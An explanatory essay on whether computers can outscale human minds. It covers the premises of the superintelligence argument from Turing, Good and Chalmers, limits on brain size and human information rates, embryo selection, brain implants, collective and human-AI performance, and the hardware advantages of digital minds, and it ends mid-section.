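# Can computers be scaled past human minds, and must they work like brains to do it?

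## What is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as calculate, converse, plan and invent. Forecasters have argued since the first electronic computers about whether machines could surpass the human mind as a whole. One well-known argument that they could combines three claims. The first is that computers are easier to scale than human minds, where scaling means getting more thinking done by adding inputs such as chips, people, data or time. The second is that machines already surpass human bodies and may surpass human minds in the same way. The third is that a machine does not need a brain-like design to have general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform well across most cognitive tasks, including new ones.

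Laid out so that a stranger can test each link, the argument runs:

1. Thinking is work that a physical system does.
2. People can give a computer more of what that work needs (speed, memory, parts, copies of itself) far more easily than they can give it to a brain.
3. In a machine with a suitable program, more of these things yields more ability, and the gains do not run out below the level of the best people.
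4. The work requires no feature found only in brains.
5. So machines can exceed people.

The claim about scaling supplies premise 2. Without it a machine might still match a person, but if enlarging it were as hard as enlarging a brain, there would be little reason to expect it to go much further. The claim about brain-like design supplies premise 4. If that one is false, builders have to find the missing feature in the brain and reproduce it, and no quantity of chips will stand in for it. (Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", on general methods beating hand-built human knowledge, is a common reference here.)

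The claim about bodies is an analogy, like those people draw from birds and aeroplanes. It lends some support to the idea that the level evolution reached is not an upper limit. Because it is not a premise, the argument still holds together without it, but with less support.

Two premises come from none of the three claims. One is that thinking is physical work. If it isn't, a bigger computer is no more relevant to it than a bigger steam engine. The other, premise 3, assumes more than its wording suggests. Extra speed becomes extra ability only where the program can use it. A desk calculator that runs a million times faster does a million times as many sums but still cannot draft a letter. The gains also have to continue past the human level, which they cannot do in every task. AI Impacts, in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), points out that people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly,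 and that a better mind would add little value to choosing lunch from a menu. Go does leave room for improvement beyond the human level, and the group thinks a wide range of other tasks do too, though it admits that it has seen no careful accounting of them.

### The terms

Scaling a computer chiefly means giving it more compute, the amount of calculation it performs or can perform. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines a FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 takes one FLOP. A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP. Engine's *AI Essentials* notes that nearly the same abbreviation is used for a machine's capacity,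 so writing the rate as FLOP/s helps avoid confusion. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, which the network learns from examples. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and −0.1. Given the inputs 0.5 and 2, it multiplies each by its weight and adds the results, 0.4 and −0.2, to get 0.2, which takes three FLOP. (Real units usually put the sum through one more simple function.) If the right answer was 0.5, weights of 1.4 and −0.1 would have produced it. A training program shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, then does the same for the next example.

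That process is called training. Inference is running the finished network with its weights fixed. In this example, inputs of 1 and 3 now give 1.1. Anyone can reproduce the unit exactly by copying its two weights to another machine, but nobody can copy a brain cell along with what it has learned.

Training and inference both use compute. The research institute Epoch AI counts training compute as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train the final version of a system. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports that models trained with more compute perform better. That is evidence for premise 3, though only for the kind of program in question and over the range of compute that people have tried.

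### Turing, Good and Chalmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the body, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing at beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He wanted to keep physical abilities out of a question about thinking, which is nearly the opposite of arguing from bodies to minds.

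Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way very different from a human's. He called this a very strong objection to his imitation game, since such a machine could think and still fail to pass for human. But he answered that if a machine did pass, nobody need worry about the objection.

Turing's argument from universality gives stronger support to premise 4. With enough storage and speed and the right program, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. What the computer is made of therefore doesn't matter. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design he never completed, was also a universal computer, though it was to run on wheels and cards. Turing therefore dismissed the electricity that brains and computers share as a very superficial similarity.

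Turing himself made two qualifications. First, he conceded that the nervous system is not a machine of definite states, and that a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may change what follows. He replied that a digital machine could still give the right sort of answer, even if it could not predict the exact one. Second, computers are equivalent only "considerations of speed apart", and differences in speed can be large. Babbage's engine would have run about 100 times slower than the computer then working at Manchester.

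In 1950, Turing thought the main thing missing was the program. The parts of his day's machines that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that pace sixty people would have needed fifty years to write the whole program. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead, which is recognisably the idea behind training. A year later he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

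In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) explained how that prediction could come true. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He was answering, among others, B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. This claim combines premises 2 and 3, and Good offered no calculation for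 the figure.

Good did not share the third claim, at least for the first machine. He expected that machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and supposed that man would probably build it "in his own image". He also thought speed alone would not be enough. Computers were likely to gain a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He allowed, however, that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain, because neurons are unreliable.

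David Chalmers (2010) was the first philosopher to write the argument out premise by premise, in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By defeaters he meant disasters, lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention.

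Chalmers gave two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, made of parts that follow laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by running a computer model accurate enough to behave as the brain does. He thought the evidence favoured a mechanical brain but did not consider the question entirely settled. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. Premise 1 is therefore a weaker claim than it may sound, because the argument does not require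 machines to be conscious.

Scaling matters at the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers made this step depend on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms probably qualify. Biological reproduction and brain emulation do not obviously qualify. Past a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. This matters for anyone who rejects premise 4. If copying brains were the only way to build an intelligent machine, the machine would be about as clever as the person copied. Going further would require something else, such as faster hardware, clusters of emulations, or changes to the copied brain.

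Going from AI+ to AI++ requires a stronger assumption, which Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it. If a first gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, even an endless series of machines ends up only about 21 percent above its starting point. Another philosopher, Thorstad, has written a reply to defenders of the explosion. The five-line chain above does not need an explosion, because its conclusion requires only one step past the best people.

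### Smarter at what?

"Smarter than a human" is neither true nor false until someone names a task or a range of tasks. A pocket calculator beats any person at long division, but nobody calls it smarter than its owner. Turing relied on the same advantage in arithmetic when he noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate.

Kevin Kelly turns this into an objection on his site, The Technium. He argues that nobody has evidence for a single scale that correctly ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and that there are only many measures for many types of cognition. That seems right, but it weakens the phrase more than the argument, because the chain can run one task at a time. Chalmers had already shown how to do this by picking an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and asking whether other abilities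 that people care about rise along with it. Someone then has to show that they do, since a machine that programs better than anyone may be no better than its makers at settling a war.

"Superhuman", in this piecemeal sense, means better than the best people at a stated task. Writers who mean something more general have to say how general. AI Impacts applies the word to a set of AI systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. The definition has to refer to a set because no single brain reaches human level by this standard, since nobody is at once the best surgeon, translator and chess player. The proof that such performance is physically possible is the whole population of human brains, counting for each task only the resources used by the one person who does it.

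### Possible, reachable, soon

"Machines can exceed people" may mean that such machines are possible in principle, that present methods will produce them, or that they will arrive soon. The chain of premises supports the claim that they are possible. The claim about present methods requires premise 3 to hold for the programs people write now, mostly neural networks trained on large amounts of data. The claim that they will arrive soon also depends on how fast compute is growing, how much is needed to exceed people, and whether anybody will stop the work.

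Something can be possible in principle without anyone being able to build it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall that repeats exactly what Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. Physics allows it, since the water has just done it, but engineers may never be able to make it happen. The group judges that the obstacles in that case, an impossibly detailed specification and chaotic motion, do not apply to building a superhuman mind. This is plausible, because building a mind does not require reproducing one exact arrangement of matter. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, but knowing this is not enough to design such a mind or predict when one will be built.

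Chalmers separated the questions of possibility, method and timing more clearly than most. He accepted that computers could surpass human minds. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His judgment about algorithms concerned the field in 2010, so later progress can overturn it without undermining his view of what is possible.

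The forecasts Chalmers collected from others show that the argument depends little on timing. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated from hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned both the estimate and his argument for it. These failed predictions are evidence against the schedules and against using hardware trends to predict dates, but not against any of the four premises. Two of the forecasts on Chalmers's list are still open. Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

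## How far can human thinking be scaled?

Premise 2 compares brains with computers, so it depends on how hard brains are to improve as well as how easy computers are to improve. Human thinking can be scaled in several ways. Evolution gave people larger brains, companies now sell tests for choosing among embryos, surgeons can connect a brain to a computer, and a society can put more people on a problem. All of these can add something, so the question is how much they add and how long they take.

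### A bigger brain

Over the last 2.5 million years, the brains of human ancestors tripled in size. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) asks what would stop human brains from growing further.

Energy is the obvious candidate for a limit. Hofman puts the brain's output at about 15 watts, or 310 kilocalories a day. An adult with plenty of food can easily supply that. A starving animal can't, because its brain must keep using energy while other organs use less. Young animals have the most trouble meeting the brain's energy needs, according to van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. A developing brain uses more energy per gram than a mature one and makes up a larger share of the body, and young animals are not yet good at finding food. Their parents have to provide the rest. Birds that hatch helpless and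 depend on their parents for food grow larger adult brains, relative to their bodies, than birds that feed themselves from the start.

Hofman nevertheless doubts that energy limits the size of the human brain. A larger heart and better blood supply could feed and cool a larger brain, and the analyses he cites suggest that heat and metabolism alone would not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the birth canal is the limit, since much of the growth can happen after birth. His view is compatible with the evidence from birds, because Van Schaik and colleagues explain why most animals never acquired a large brain, while Hofman asks what would limit brain growth in a species that could meet its energy needs.

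Hofman's answer is that wiring sets the limit. If each of a brain's U units connected to every other, the brain would need U(U − 1) connections, so ten units would need 90 and twenty would need 380. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only some of the others, but wiring still takes up a growing share of their volume as they get larger. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance nerve fibres, makes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans. His formula predicts that it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size.

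Signals also take time to cross a large brain. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) estimates the delay under two wiring plans. The human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons. If each connected directly to all the rest, the wires would push the neurons so far apart that a signal would take seconds to travel between them. If neurons connect densely only to their neighbours and each sends one long fibre elsewhere, the delay falls to about 20 milliseconds. For a mouse, the same plan gives a delay of 0.6 milliseconds. These estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so, but they clearly show that delays are longer in bigger brains, even with sensible wiring. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up room and so lengthen the paths around them.

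Hofman used the wiring trend to estimate an upper limit on brain size. Across monkeys, apes and humans, doubling the volume of the brain multiplies its grey matter by about 1.98 and its white matter by about 2.36. He extended both trends to brains larger than any primate's and subtracted the two volumes from the total, which leaves the space for everything outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. This space peaks when the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrinks to nothing at about 8,750. Hofman takes the peak as the point of greatest processing power because he expects a larger brain to be worse at integrating the work of its parts.

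He puts modern humans at about two-thirds of that maximum. This must refer to processing power, because a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres has only about 40 percent of the critical volume. The best brain of the present design would therefore be about 50 percent more powerful than the current human brain. An older model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, which Hofman also cites, leaves even less room for improvement. It places the human brain 20 to 30 percent below an optimum at about twice its present volume.

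The exact figures are not very reliable. Hofman's upper limit is about six times the size of the largest brain in his data, and he assumes, without measuring it, that processing power varies with the space left outside the cortex. He also assumes a fixed brain design, though he allows that evolution might add new structures or specialise old ones. Sperm whales have brains of about 8 kilograms, so brains with other proportions can grow larger. Still, in both models the gain from size alone is well below a doubling, and nobody knows how to grow such a brain. Van Schaik and colleagues note that brain size explains only a modest share of the differences in intelligence among living people.

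### Ten bits a second

Perhaps a brain of the same size could run faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister described the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Researchers measure it by counting the outcomes the person could have produced, taking the logarithm to base 2, and dividing by the time taken. They treat variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key, as noise.

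A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit once the reader knows what came before it, compared with nearly five bits for a letter chosen at random from the 26. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Typing speed drops sharply when the letters are random, which suggests that the fingers are not the main constraint.

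Zheng and Meister make the same calculation for competitive games of memory:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits (4.3 × 10^19 arrangements) | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits (52! orders) | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

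Their full list runs from about 5 bits a second for choosing between buttons to between 30 and 50 for recognising an object in half a second, so "about 10" is a rough centre, and some tasks lie several times above it. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the method to 1952, when Hick found that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, as they would if people processed information at a fixed rate. Fitts later found a similarly steady rate when people moved their hands to targets.

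Estimates of how fast speech carries information depend on whether one counts sounds or words. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that languages carry about 39 bits a second on average. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that the 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, but those with fewer bits per syllable are spoken faster, so their rates are nearly the same. Reaching 39 bits a second takes almost eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each. Because a listener who follows the sentence can predict much of the sound, Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison ...*, gives separate figures of 39 bits a second for sounds and about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister also get 13,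 based on a comfortable lecturing speed of 160 words a minute.

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second covers only what a person picks out or chooses to do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals that control the body, and that counting them would give a vastly higher rate. He is right that it leaves them out, and the nervous system as a whole handles far more than 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

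The 10-bit figure also doesn't measure how much work goes into each choice. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true has produced one bit. The figure is therefore no evidence that human thought is shallow, and dividing a computer's FLOP/s by it doesn't show how far ahead the computer is.

The figure does limit how fast a person can take in what others know and pass on what they have worked out. Someone who learned at 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning might add to this, but they have seen no convincing account of how. Each new person also has to start from nothing, whereas anyone can copy the weights of a neural network.

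People also seem to think about only one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, though a player who could examine a hundred at once would have a large advantage. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this, because a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister calculate that the prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons to make 5,000 fly brains. They have found no viable explanation for the bottleneck, and nobody knows where adding brain tissue might speed up thought.

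### Choosing among embryos

If brains can't easily grow, perhaps parents can select for better ones. Clinics can already rank embryos from in vitro fertilisation by genetic scores, and the expected gain from taking the top one is a product of two numbers:

gain = expected best of n draws × spread of predicted scores

The first number comes from statistics alone. The largest of ten random values from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and for IQ in the general population it is 15 points. The second number is smaller than 15, because siblings differ less than strangers do and a genetic test picks up only some of the differences. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then beat a random one by an average of 1.54 × 7.5,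 or about 11.5 IQ points.

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. The best of 100 is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 18.8 points, which is only about 7 more than the best of 10.

The assumed spread is also generous. One way to get 7.5 is to suppose that genes with simple additive effects account for half the variance in IQ, that half of this variance lies between siblings, and that the test detects all of it. The variance in IQ is 15², or 225, and the square root of a quarter of that is 7.5. No existing test comes close to detecting all the additive genetic variance between siblings. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) puts the gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 2.5 points with the predictors available at the time. Dividing by 1.54 gives a spread of about 1.6, roughly a fifth of what Shulman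 and Bostrom assumed.

Karavani and colleagues also tested the idea on 28 large families whose children had already grown up. They used height, which genetic scores predict much better than they predict IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

Predictors have improved since then. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was telling clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among 100 embryos. That implies a spread of about 2.4 points. The gain is the company's own estimate, and it can't be checked until the children are old enough to take an IQ test.

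The whole approach is slow because the children have to grow up. An embryo chosen in 2026 will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s and will probably need several more years of training to do research. Shulman and Bostrom considered a way to repeat the selection without waiting for a child to be born and grow up between rounds. A laboratory could turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos, and select again. They thought five rounds might add up to 65 points, though this applies the additive model well beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but nobody has reported a human birth from such eggs. Even if the procedure worked in humans, the resulting child would still need the usual twenty years to grow up.

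### Connecting brains to computers

An implant in an adult doesn't require that wait. A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, stimulates it, or does both. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow.

This assumes that people finish thoughts faster than their fingers can express them. Zheng and Meister doubt it, and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second. They suggest he could just as well use a telephone. Their best evidence comes from blindfolded Rubik's Cube competitions, where competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the bottleneck, turning it would take most of the time.

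*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates several things that "bandwidth" can refer to in a brain implant: how many neural signals it records, how much of their content a computer can decode, and how much of that the person would confirm as what they meant to express. Adding electrodes increases the number of signals and improves the decoding, which is valuable to someone who can't speak or move. But it may do little to help a person form their next intention faster.

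When a decoder detects a word in the language areas of the brain, the person may be about to say it, but they may also be reading it, imagining it or deciding against it. Only the person can settle which, and they have to do so at their own speed. Prediction can reduce how often they have to choose, as it does on a phone keyboard.

Jiang also gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that people have a much faster hidden stream of thought. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. One proposed reason is that mammalian muscles are built from much the same proteins, so commands have to reach them within similar windows of time. A brain that formed intentions hundreds of times faster than its body could act on them would need timing it never evolved to have. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Jiang's article is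 a perspective that reports no experiment, and Jiang treats the existence of a faster inner stream as an open empirical question. All the measured rates come from people using their natural bodies.

Writing information into the brain is hard for a different reason. A pianist's skill depends on the shape of the hands, the strength of particular muscles and years of corrected mistakes, and copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not supply those. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice by giving richer feedback, but could not replace practice. Jiang sets aside the question of whether an implant could one day write in facts or abstract ideas, which is arguably the question that matters most for scaling thought.

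So far, brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Zheng and Meister cite one that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of the typist they describe. In 2024 Neuralink said that its first patient had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second. That is remarkable for someone who is paralysed, but it only approaches the rate an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse.

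Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a test on people published in April 2026, found rates between 0.32 and 0.47 bits a second for a headband and between 4.78 and 6.37 for a mouse. The headband picks up signals through the skin of the forehead, so its low rates are weak evidence about implants.

Even Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics and would profit from a higher limit on the speed of human thought, accepts that a limit exists. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he reads the evidence as showing a consistent bottleneck below 50 bits a second. An implant that reached that limit would be several times faster than typing, but it would not speed up thinking itself.

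### More people

The best case for scaling human thought rests on counting a whole society, rather than an individual brain, as the unit that thinks. About 10,000 years ago there were perhaps five million people on Earth, with brains about as large as today's. There are now more than eight billion, and together they build spacecraft and sequence genomes. On this view, the unit that thinks has grown more than a thousandfold without any improvement in individual brains.

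*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) gives the fullest version of this argument. European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were no less intelligent, but they lacked the locals' inherited knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them. No single person had worked all of this out. Each generation copied the last and added a few improvements. Larger and better-connected populations produce more improvements and lose fewer of them. Henrich argues that the reverse happened in Tasmania, where a few thousand people, cut off from the Australian mainland by rising seas, appear to have given up bone tools and fishing. Archaeologists dispute that interpretation, and the Tasmanians may have stopped needing those things.

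Division of labour extends human thinking further because people can rely on knowledge they don't have themselves, as a surgeon does when using steel tools without knowing how to make steel. In 2015 two teams of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have built the two detectors they used alone. Institutions such as universities, courts and markets keep strangers cooperating like this for longer than a lifetime.

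How well a small group thinks may also depend on more than its members' intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave varied tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Equal turn-taking and skill at reading emotions predicted a group's overall performance better than its members' intelligence, which predicted it only weakly. Later researchers have disagreed about how much individual intelligence matters, and some have found that it explains most of the result.

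The gap between brains and computers therefore looks smaller than it does when we compare one person with one machine, since a machine that outthinks any individual doesn't necessarily outthink a civilisation.

But societies run into the same wiring problem as brains. A group of ten people has 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of 100 has 4,950. People talk at a few tens of bits a second at best. The software engineer Fred Brooks (1975) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because those who know the work have to stop and teach the newcomers. Organisations respond much as the cortex does, with dense links inside departments and a few long ones between them. This works well when a problem can be divided into parts, but badly when the solution depends on seeing all the parts together, because one person then has to understand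 them all.

Sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working to increase it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period, keeping up the pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the paper reports that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

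If that continues, the number of researchers must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, reaching 16 times its present level in 52 years. No human population grows that fast. Countries have managed so far by sending a larger share of people into research, and there is still plenty of talent to find, since most of the world's gifted children never go into research. But that share will stop rising well short of 100 percent.

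This result should be read with care because the measure is strict. It counts a constant percentage gain as constant output, even though adding 35 percent to a chip with a billion transistors is a much larger absolute step than adding 35 percent to one with a few thousand. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that productivity has tended to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, in which case we should expect the growth rate to fall.

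If research gets harder because people have already found the easy ideas, it gets harder for any researcher, human or not. Chalmers worried about this kind of diminishing return. Only the part of the decline in research productivity that comes from human limits, such as longer training and more difficult coordination, supports premise 2. Bloom and colleagues did not separate these two causes.

### People with machines

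People think better with good tools, and they have used tools for thinking since they first kept accounts on clay. If AI is another such tool, human ability might rise as AI improves, and machines would never surpass people who use them. This requires a person working with AI to do better than the AI alone.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) collected 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, while creative tasks, such as writing, showed gains. Adding the AI system helped when people were better at the task than the system, but adding people when the system was better made the result worse, presumably because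 they overruled it in the wrong places.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used systems far weaker than today's, so the average is now mainly of historical interest. Later work still finds that the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored 76 percent, and those with only their usual references scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

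Untrained users do worse still. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models given the full scenario directly named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who discussed the scenario with the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. They often left out details the model needed or failed to act on a correct suggestion. Some of these failures come from bad interface design, which designers can improve.

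The results are better in ordinary office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. AI helped these individuals, but it did so by taking the place of a second person.

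## Why do computers scale more easily than brains, and what limits them?

A company needs only enough chips to run another copy of an AI system, whereas a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. This is one of several differences that support premise 2.

Two writers described most of these differences before today's systems existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five concern hardware (faster parts, faster signals, more parts, more storage and better reliability) and five concern software (editing, copying, shared goals, shared memories and new specialised modules). Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers much of the same ground and pays more attention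 to what each advantage depends on. Both describe what a digital mind could do if somebody built one, so neither is evidence that anybody can build one.

### Speed and distance

Bostrom compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), with a microprocessor, which runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz). The microprocessor's rate is ten million times higher, but that doesn't mean a computer thinks ten million times faster.

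A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, while one tick of a computer's clock moves a calculation forward by only a small step. As Good pointed out, the brain also has billions of neurons working in parallel, which makes up for much of their slowness.

Neurons are slow, which limits how many steps the brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred such steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. A chip can take billions in a second, which helps in tasks like long division, where each step needs the result of the one before.

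Finished work is a better basis for comparing speeds. Today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually write tens of words a second, while the fast typist in Zheng and Meister's paper writes two. The model is only ten or a few tens of times faster because it has to perform an enormous number of operations to produce each word.

That is still a useful lead. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. But he also notes that newer computers have gained power mostly by doing more things at once. The benefit of that depends on how much of a job people can divide up, which Amdahl's law expresses as a formula:

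speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the job that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors. If f is 90 percent, 1,000 processors finish the job about 9.9 times faster than one does, and adding more can never make it more than 10 times faster. People often use the extra processors to take on a larger job instead. Sotala therefore suspects that parallel hardware might give a mind something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once, rather than faster thinking.

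Signals also travel faster in machines than in brains, so a machine can be larger without its parts taking longer to communicate. Suppose any part of a thinking system must be able to send a signal to any other part and get a reply within 10 milliseconds, which allows 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so the two most distant parts can be 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that width has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom puts the limit for an electronic system at about 6 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, which is consistent with signals moving at about 70 percent of the speed of light, close to their speed in optical fibre.

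A human brain takes up about 0.0014 cubic metres, one-eightieth of the volume Bostrom's calculation allows for a brain. It probably still misses the 10-millisecond target, because most of its fibres are much slower than the fastest ones. Wen and Chklovskii estimated about 20 milliseconds for the human neocortex.

However, a machine as large as a dwarf planet would lose some of its speed advantage. Light travels 15 centimetres during one tick of a 2 GHz chip, while a fast nerve signal travels 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds between two firings of a neuron at its peak rate. Relative to the speed of its parts, signals therefore take longer to cross a large computer than a brain. A processor on one side of Bostrom's dwarf planet would wait 20 million ticks for a reply from the other. To reduce such delays, engineers use the same rack for chips that exchange data often.

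### Memory, reliability and editing

People can hold only about four or five items in working memory. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips, but he expects digital minds to have larger working memories and to immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through slowly.

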